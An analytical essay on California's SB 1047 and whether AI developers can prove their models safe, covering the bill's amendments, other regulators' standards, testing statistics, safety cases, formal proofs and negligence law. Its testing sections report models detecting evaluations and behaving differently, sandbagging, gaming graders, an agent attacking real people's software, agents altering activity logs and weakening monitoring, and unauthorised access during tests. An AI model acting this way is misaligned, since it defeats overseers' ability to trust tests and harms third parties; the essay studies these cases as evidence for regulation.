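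The committee was right about the text, but it was strange to start by requiring every company to ask a question that most could not yet answer. On 16 April, lawmakers made this step optional by changing the March text, which said a developer "shall" determine whether its model qualifies, to say that it "may". The same amendments renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption", a more accurate name because a model that qualified escaped most of the bill's duties.

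### Release without a determination

A developer without a positive safety determination could still train its model, but first it had to protect the weights against theft, be able to shut the model down, follow official guidance and industry best practices, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm if it did. The developer could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

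If the tests after training did not clear the model, the developer could still release it, but first had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using the model, or altered versions of it, to cause critical harm. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace any such harm to the model and the user responsible. The bill prohibited release only if an unreasonable risk remained despite these measures.

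Some of the bill's reporting requirements would have been unnecessary if it had barred companies from running models they knew to be dangerous. A developer without a determination had to file a certification every year describing the "nature and magnitude" of any hazardous capabilities its model had or might have. The developer also had to assess the risk that following its own protocol would not be enough to prevent harm.

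For most companies, then, the determination was a way to avoid duties. It mattered much more to companies that publish their weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, monitor users and ban them. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. An open model with a hazardous capability would therefore have had trouble passing the release test that applied to models without a determination. For open models, the determination was close to a requirement for release, although the bill did not make it one.

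The Assembly privacy committee found another possible gap in the bill's requirement that developers "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Citing a dictionary, the committee argued that "refrain" might only require a developer to try its best not to release such a model. That reading seems unlikely, because the sentence began by listing what a developer "shall" do, but the committee replaced the wording with an outright prohibition.

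### Reasonable assurance and the end of the exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a developer originally had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. On 5 June, lawmakers changed this to a requirement to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to having one. The developer still had to include a margin for safety and account for possible modifications.

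The old wording focused on what might still be possible, and a skilled critic can nearly always think of another possibility. Under the new wording, the test was how well the evidence supported a conclusion. The bill now expressly did not require certainty, so it was harder to argue that any remaining doubt was disqualifying. The Senate committee had already noted that "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that people might worry about how to interpret it.

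The new test for the exemption lasted about two weeks. In amendments proposed for its hearing on 18 June, the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption. One of its reasons was the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 objection, which it quoted as correct. The Senate committee had rejected the same objection in April. The objection was stronger then, because developers still had to determine before training whether they could make the finding. By June that step was optional, and a developer could test the finished model instead.

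The Assembly committee's other reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. In a statement that the Senate committee quotes, Wiener had instead described the size threshold as the point at which developers should begin testing, because nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in larger models without tests. On that view, it makes sense to exempt a large model that passes the tests.

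There is a good argument that removing the exemption raised costs without making anyone safer. The first models above the threshold might well have had no hazardous capability, so the exemption could have applied often. A company several months behind its competitors could have claimed it by pointing to a stronger model that had already qualified. After June, the bill required both kinds of developer to write and maintain a full protocol, protect their weights, assess their models and eventually pay for audits. A developer could still argue in its protocol that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but this no longer excused it from the other duties.

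The argument is convincing if developers' findings are accurate. But if a company wrongly concluded that its model was harmless, the exemption would have left a dangerous model without the shutdown capability and security measures it needed. Removing the exemption therefore gave some protection against mistaken or self-serving findings. Whether that protection justified the added burden depends on how often companies would have been wrong, and nobody had data on that.

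The safety and security protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance, but what it had to assure also changed. Under the June committee text, it had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Reasonableness therefore applied both to the developer's confidence and to the size of the risk. A company could meet this standard with a model it knew could help a terrorist, provided it had good grounds for trusting its safeguards.

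When lawmakers replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care in August, they also removed other parts of the proof procedure. According to Calvin, they eliminated the penalty of perjury, the Frontier Model Division, and the duty to specify tests before training. Developers would instead record the tests before deployment, because testing is trial and error and a company might not know in advance which tests it will need. That is a sensible description of research, but the change weakened the protection against developers choosing tests that their models were likely to pass.

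### How other fields require proof

Advocates of proof before release often compare AI with industries where companies already need permission. Those systems vary a great deal, including in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Field | What the company must do | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the US | Show that the drug is safe and effective for its stated use | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval |
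| US nuclear reactors | Provide the basis for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | No licence |
| US airliner systems | Show that each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, around one in a billion per flight hour | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No certification |
| New chemicals in the US | Give notice and hand over the safety data it has | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The agency must restrict or prohibit the chemical |
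| SB 1047, March 2024 | Determine whether it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | The developer, subject to a later lawsuit | Release with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remains |

Drug approval comes closest to the popular idea of proving safety. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse an application if the tests fail to show that the drug is safe, even if they do not show that it is dangerous. But the FDA judges safety for a particular use and weighs the risks against the benefits, so it may approve a cancer drug that damages the heart and refuse a headache pill that does the same.

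Trials also miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A side effect that kills one in 50,000 could easily go unnoticed until the drug is on sale.

The NRC's test and the middle version of SB 1047 both use the phrase "reasonable assurance." The Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of public health and safety, and the commission must have reasonable assurance of that protection before it licenses a reactor. Neither phrase means zero risk or is defined by a single number. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring more than that.

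"Reasonable assurance" works as a standard in nuclear licensing partly because applicants can learn what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects from decades of detailed rules on reactor design, staffing and emergency plans. SB 1047 would have used the same phrase for AI without comparable rules.

The commission also has numerical safety goals. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper by Wasil and colleagues, lists them and proposes a similar approach for AI. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to certain other risks of death that people already face. If one person in 2,000 dies in other accidents each year, reactors may add at most one death per two million people a year. The paper also gives a limit for serious core damage of once in 10,000 years per reactor, so a hundred reactors that just met it would together have about one such accident a century. These goals guide the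 commission, but the legal test remains reasonable assurance.

In aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure applies to each possible catastrophic system failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to system failures, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the risk among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

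No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has two independent computers and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the target. But if a shared software fault shuts down both computers once in ten million hours, the risk is a hundred times too high. The proof depends on knowing the parts and all the ways they can fail together, and whether anyone can know a large AI model that well is a separate question.

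Chemical manufacturers have to prove the least. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, but it does not have to run a standard set of safety tests first. Until 2016, it could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Now the agency must reach a decision, and the manufacturer can proceed without restrictions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency has too little information to judge, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical.

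SB 1047's ban on release also used the phrase "unreasonable risk," which appears in federal chemical law. The EPA may not consider costs when it decides whether a new chemical's risk is unreasonable. In accident law, however, whether it is reasonable to leave out a precaution depends partly on its cost. SB 1047 did not define the phrase, so a court would have had to decide whether to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

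None of these fields requires a company to prove that its product cannot cause serious harm. In each, however, a public agency must act or make a finding before an ordinary release. No version of SB 1047 required this, and even the strictest left the decision to release with the developer.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator list the main risks from advanced AI and set an acceptable limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that its activities keep every risk below the limit, even if there is no clear evidence of danger.

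The paper offers sample limits only as illustrations. The limit is 1 in 100,000 both for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control with catastrophic results. It is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

These figures lack a unit, whereas the nuclear and aviation figures are useful partly because they have one. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is different from the same risk per model. If ten companies each released five models a year, and each model carried a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. A law would have to specify the period and whether the limit applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

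The proposal also differs from the positive safety determination in what the developer has to prove. SB 1047's determination was about the model's abilities, including those an expert could bring out later. The proposal limits risk, which also depends on the company's conduct. *Affirmative safety* therefore asks for evidence of good information security, because a thief who steals the weights can ignore the developer's safeguards. It also asks for a safety culture that outsiders can assess, as inspectors already do at nuclear plants, and for plans to detect and handle an emergency.

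The technical evidence comes in three kinds. Behavioural evidence covers what a model does, including when testers attack it. Cognitive evidence covers what happens inside it. The paper describes two hypothetical models that behave identically in every test, although one follows instructions only when it thinks somebody is watching. A developer would have to show that its tools could distinguish the two by examining only their internal workings. Developmental evidence covers how the developer built the model, and could ideally include mathematical proof that the training process produces a system with certain safety properties. Much of this evidence did not yet exist for frontier models in 2024, according to the paper.

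A developer could present all of this to the regulator in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines one as an organised argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries already use them. The Future of Life Institute has proposed risk tiers whose requirements could include official approval of a safety plan before training and a safety case before deployment. This would avoid the problem with SB 1047's first drafts, because before training a developer would only have to show how it planned to keep the work safe, not assess the abilities of a model it had not yet built.

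## Whether tests can show that a model is not dangerous

A single success shows that a model can do something dangerous. But if a thousand testers fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may all have asked in the wrong way. The "reasonably exclude" standard in the first drafts of SB 1047 required a developer to decide which explanation was right and to have good evidence for its answer.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

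Suppose a developer sends its model 3,000 requests for help with a weapon, and the model never gives dangerous help. If each request has the same chance p of getting dangerous help, and the results are independent, the chance that all 3,000 requests fail to get it is (1 − p)^3000. That is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent, and less when p is higher. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model gives dangerous help on at most about one in 1,000 such requests. The same arithmetic applies to a drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a side effect.

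At a rate of one failure in 1,000, 100 million uses of this kind would still produce 100,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but nobody could tell from 3,000 trials. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

Most people who use a chatbot don't want a weapon, so only a small share of 100 million uses could lead to failures of this kind. If 1,000 of those uses were requests from would-be attackers, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean about one success, which could be enough to cause serious harm if the weapon were biological.

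Engineers faced this problem long ago with software for aircraft and reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered how someone with no prior opinion of a program should judge its reliability from a record without failures. Under their assumptions, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. If one trial of a model counts as one hour, a model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure has a chance of about 1 in 33,000 of handling the next 100 million similar requests without one.

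Someone who already has strong reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons and hardly at all from the test. Bridge builders often have such reasons, because they understand the forces involved and can make a beam strong enough for twice the load it will carry. Software rarely has a comparable measure of stress, because a small change in the input can change the result completely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost never encounter any particular one of these faults, but a system with 5,000 of them would fail about once a year.

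Repairing a model also weakens the evidence from tests it has passed, because a repair can introduce a new fault. If a developer finds a weakness and retrains the model, the earlier results are from a slightly different version.

Testing is still useful for measuring more common failures. Three thousand trials are more than enough to show that a customer-service model gives wrong advice about refunds less than once in 500 conversations. Testing is less useful for very rare failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

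### Why AI models are harder to test than the arithmetic assumes

The 0.1 percent limit holds only if the trials are independent. A developer might get its 3,000 requests by writing ten questions and rewording each of them 300 times. If the model refuses all versions of a question for the same reason, the developer has in effect run ten trials, not 3,000. With no failures in ten trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 26 percent.

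The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability for one user from its reliability for another. With AI models, testing and real use can differ greatly. A tester may spend an hour in a chat window, while a user may give the model access to a laboratory database and work with it for months.

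An attacker also chooses requests deliberately. If each new wording has a 0.1 percent chance of getting past a model's refusals, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then publish the wording that worked, and the model may fail nearly every time someone copies it.

Finally, the developer has to notice the failures, or the tests will be counted as clean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 of these transcripts would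 have had about a 94 percent chance of containing none of the three. The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Even careful testers may fail to find an ability that the model has. The company with the unclear biological result could have asked vague questions, or stopped after two weeks when an attacker would have kept trying for a year. It might also have tested a version trained to refuse, and so measured the model's refusals more than its knowledge. A developer can reduce this problem by training a copy of the model to answer everything and testing the copy. If the copy does much better, the first test understated the model's ability. If it does no better, the developer has ruled out refusals as the reason for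 the low score, but someone else may still know a better way to draw out the ability.

Showing that a model is not dangerous is also difficult because it can be modified after testing. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable with strict safeguards and Claude Mythos with some of them lifted for approved users. A tester who sees only Fable's refusals learns little about what Mythos can do. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with some skill can remove its safeguards. The developer can usefully test the worst modifications it can think of, but it cannot test those that depend on tools and training methods invented after the release.

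### Models that suspect a test

Some AI models behave differently when tested, unlike ordinary software. This matters most for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats or breaks rules. It matters for tests of ability only if the model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

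AISI's later testing suggests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, as described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test before release, in 96 percent of episodes (complete runs of the model on a task), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

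The 96 percent figure measures how often the possibility of a test came up, not how often the model concluded it was in one or changed its behaviour. The figure for ordinary use matters just as much. If it were also 96 percent, the model would have no way to tell tests from ordinary use, and its behaviour in tests might be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it were 2 percent, the test results would deserve much less trust.

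Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour more directly. Its investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge then scored each transcript from an automated audit. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the size or even the direction of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model might have avoided sabotage when it suspected a test, or it might have made a trivial choice differently.

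The effect was large in one small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice ran the experiment in only a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, a tester who saw only the 7 percent figure would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the line by a factor of almost five. More trials with the same prompt would not have corrected the error, because the line would have affected those runs too.

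A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

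A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the real failure rate is higher by a fixed amount. It could make tests more realistic, but it would have to know which details the model used to recognize them, and a model that is better at spotting tests would need even more realistic ones.

### What developers have concluded about their own models

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold of dangerous ability set in the company's policy. The policy required the safeguards if a model had reached that threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below. Anthropic had established that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. With Opus 4, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model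 would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This is a real example of the imaginary company's unclear test result. Under the March 2024 text of SB 1047, Anthropic could hardly have certified a positive safety determination for Opus 4, since a developer also had to rule out that its model came close to a hazardous capability. It would have had to use the bill's other route and release the model with safeguards. Anthropic's own policy led to much the same result, because the uncertainty led the company to add protections but did not stop the release.

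By 2026, Anthropic had gone from being unable to rule out dangerous abilities to reporting them. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "to cause serious damage". Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A developer that concludes this cannot reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, unless it argues that the help makes the task only slightly easier.

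The same system card puts the model below Anthropic's next threshold, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty". That might amount to reasonable assurance, but it would be a weak basis for excluding the danger with a margin for safety. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concedes that its models may give such attackers significant help, so the finding that a model is below the threshold depends partly on the new definition.

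Anthropic used an argument by comparison for Claude Opus 5. The model's July *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions). SB 1047's shortcut for weaker models worked in a similar way. Such an argument is only as reliable as the original assessment. Three weeks after the system card, and about two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents.

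The evidence from OpenAI and Google also does not rule out danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that the company also disclosed that its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Given these cases, OpenAI could no longer dismiss as far-fetched the possibility that an agent could cause harm by evading its controls. The cases do not show, however, that an OpenAI model could cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

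Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. This is some evidence of good behaviour, and a developer might use it to support a claim of reasonable assurance, but it would not be enough to exclude the danger. AISI saw the same model write in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, and a model that can detect monitoring may behave well in tests even if it would not do so otherwise.

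All three companies released these models anyway, and neither their own policies nor SB 1047's second route required them to exclude every dangerous ability first. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. If the "reasonably exclude" standard had been the only route to release, it would probably have kept the strongest models of 2026 off the market.

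### Two safety cases

In a safety case, developers can argue that their model is unable to cause the harm, or that it is able to but their safeguards will prevent it. These two arguments have different weaknesses.

An argument from inability might conclude that a model cannot help a beginner make a certain pathogen, and it might go like this:

1. A beginner cannot make the pathogen without help at three difficult steps.
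2. The developer's tests cover those steps.
3. The testers tried as hard to get useful answers as a real attacker would.
4. The model did badly, and not on purpose.
5. No likely modification would improve its answers enough to matter.

The tests directly support only the first half of the fourth premise. Biologists have to supply the first premise, and the last is a forecast. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each of the five premises, and they are independent, it can be only about 77 percent sure that all of them are true. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is harmless, though it may still be.

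A developer can be much surer than that about a weak model. A model that gets simple laboratory questions wrong even after special training would almost certainly fail at the difficult steps. As models improve, the third and fifth premises become harder to defend, and eventually a model passes the test and the argument no longer holds. Anthropic reached that point in 2026 for help with known weapons.

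A developer who argues from safeguards starts by conceding that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model to build a weapon, filters stop 99 percent of them, and monitoring catches 90 percent of the rest in time. One person a year gets through. If one in ten such people could complete an attack, the developer should expect about one attack every ten years. These numbers are invented, but a real argument needs estimates of the same quantities.

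This estimate is weak because it assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. People skilled enough to get past the filters are probably also good at avoiding attention. If monitoring catches only 20 percent of them, eight get through, and the expected number of attacks rises from one in ten years to almost one a year. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software. When separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second version helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

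The argument also depends on the filters being switched on. Anthropic first used its strict biological filters in May 2025, as part of the safeguards that justified the release of Opus 4. The Next Web reports, from Anthropic's own account, that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody was monitoring the exchanges.

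Anthropic later used another model to search these exchanges for dangerous biology. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, but it now thinks it more likely that other problems of this kind exist. Both conclusions seem right. The gap appears to have caused no harm, but a central premise of the safety case was false for eleven months without Anthropic knowing.

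The figure for how many attackers the filters stop is just as uncertain. Anthropic had run bug bounties, in which it invited outsiders to try to get forbidden biological information past its filters. In October 2026, it compared the bounty results with those of a new automated attack system, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and it took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. It would therefore have been too optimistic to treat the bounty results as the most an attacker could achieve. Anthropic can now use the system to improve its filters, but an attacker may build a similar one.

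Outside reviewers have doubted how much confidence these arguments justify. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic later corrected its February assessment of biological and chemical risk from very low to low because it had overlooked the contractor platforms.

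Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that models might be aware of being tested more often than it believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the first claim for now, but stresses Anthropic's admission that many of the others would fail without it. He would put the overall risk at medium, and notes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Without numbers, a regulator could not compare Anthropic's "low" with a limit such as 1 in 100,000.

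Part of the argument rests on experience with Anthropic's earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini also have a formula for this kind of evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty safe models, the chance that the next one is unsafe would be 1 in 22. Anthropic has other evidence, so its real position is better than this. But the formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true of a much more capable model.

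A safety case is still more useful than a list of test scores because critics can identify which premise they doubt. Thezvi could object to particular claims, and METR could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. But the safety cases published so far are better at identifying uncertainties than at resolving them.

### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof avoids the main weakness of testing because it covers every case at once. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without checking each pair. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bringing this kind of assurance to AI. The approach needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will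 meet the specification in the world as described. The proof may instead show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

Until recently, an obvious objection to formal verification was the labour it required. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small central part of an operating system. AI has greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives an example: single-threaded test programs built from one of the libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude has also speeded up work in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude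 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before their November release, these models produced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

If proofs are becoming easier to produce, the main obstacle may be stating what a developer should prove. A memory error is easy to define because it concerns only what a program does inside a computer, whereas "causes no serious harm" concerns people, laboratories and power grids. To turn SB 1047's weapons clause into mathematics, somebody would have to define "mass casualties", which the bill did not do. They would also have to define "materially enabled" and describe everything an ordinary person could find out without the model, even though that information changes every day. A model could also help an attacker without giving any single dangerous answer, since the plan drawn from forty virology papers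 could arrive as several hundred harmless replies.

A narrower property is easier to state but may still be very hard to prove. For example, a rule could require that a model never write out the exact genetic sequence of the smallpox virus. This requirement is precise, because the sequence is a fixed string of letters. But to prove that a model meets it, a verifier would have to account for every possible input and for billions of weights that no engineer chose. The proofs for the 123 libraries are about conventional programs and attempt nothing like this, so proving things about the model itself is still difficult.

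The developer could get around this by adding a short conventional program that compares everything the model writes with the sequence and blocks a match. Claude could probably prove such a program correct in an afternoon. But the developer would still have to state what is dangerous, because the program would let through the sequence with one letter changed, the sequence in two halves, or instructions for assembling it from purchased pieces. A trained filter like Anthropic's is much better at recognising these variations, but it is also a neural network, and "recognises every dangerous variation" is no more precise than the original aim.

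The argument that the statement is the main obstacle is therefore strong for weapons, where the harm depends on what people do with a model's answers. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because many of them exploit faults that programmers can define exactly. A proof that a water company's software has no such faults would protect the company whichever model the attacker used. But a developer could not offer this as proof about its model unless it knew that every important target had the same protection.

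Even if the harm were defined perfectly, a proof of safety would still depend on a description of the world. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A proof that no beginner could make a pathogen with an AI model's help would have to assume what beginners can do. Researchers can find that out only by watching beginners try, and those trials would have all the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such case in 1993. Some of the 123 libraries may now come close to being such a case, but an AI model that anyone can use for almost any purpose does not.

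## What reasonable care requires of an AI developer

A court can judge whether an AI developer was careful, even though nobody can yet prove that a powerful model will never help cause a disaster. American courts routinely judge this in negligence cases, where someone sues over harm caused by another person's carelessness. The final version of SB 1047 took its standard from negligence law, so how courts decide those cases is the best guide to what the bill would have required.

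### How a negligence case works

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause. It covers AI companies, though it doesn't mention them. An injured person who sues must prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the law compensates that kind of injury.

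In the hypothetical attack, a beginner follows a model's plan and three hundred people die. If the victims' families sued the developer, they would probably have little trouble showing that it owed the victims a duty of care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes negligence law as a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, and the duty protects strangers as well as customers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argued, before SB 1047 passed, that AI developers already owed this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk.

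To establish breach, the families might show that the developer knew its filters missed questions in Portuguese and did nothing about it. They would then have to show that this failure caused the deaths, which they could not do if the attacker had asked every question in English.

A negligence claim requires damage, which is easy to prove after three hundred deaths. Anthropic's strict biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, apparently without hurting anyone, so nobody could win compensation even if that was careless.

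Negligence law also gives much weaker protection against losing money than against injury. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine, because a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss exists only in narrow circumstances. SB 1047 would have gone further, since a model that stole $600 million on its own could have caused a critical harm without injuring anyone.

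A 2025 California law that Ramakrishnan cites prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the federal judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand decided whether the barge's owner was partly at fault by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is a breach if B is less than P × L.

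Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a precaution's cost should be compared with how much it lowers the expected loss. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and a developer could make it less likely by spending $20 million on better filters and monitoring. If this cuts the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the expected loss falls from $10 million to $2 million. The developer would spend $20 million to save $8 million, so omitting the precaution is not a breach. If the probability instead falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, the expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million. The precaution then saves $80 million, and omitting it is a breach.

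In both cases the precaution removes four-fifths of the risk. The answer changes only because the starting probability is different. The dividing line is a probability of 1 in 400, where the saving is exactly $20 million. Nobody knows whether a real model's risk is above or below that line, because there is no record of $10 billion AI disasters to calculate a rate from, and tests are poor at measuring very rare failures. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method judged only by its past successes, a company would need 398 safe models in a row before the chance that the next one was unsafe fell to 1 in 400.

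The size of the loss is almost as uncertain. If the disaster were a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a developer would have to take the same precaution at any probability above 1 in 40,000, a much lower dividing line.

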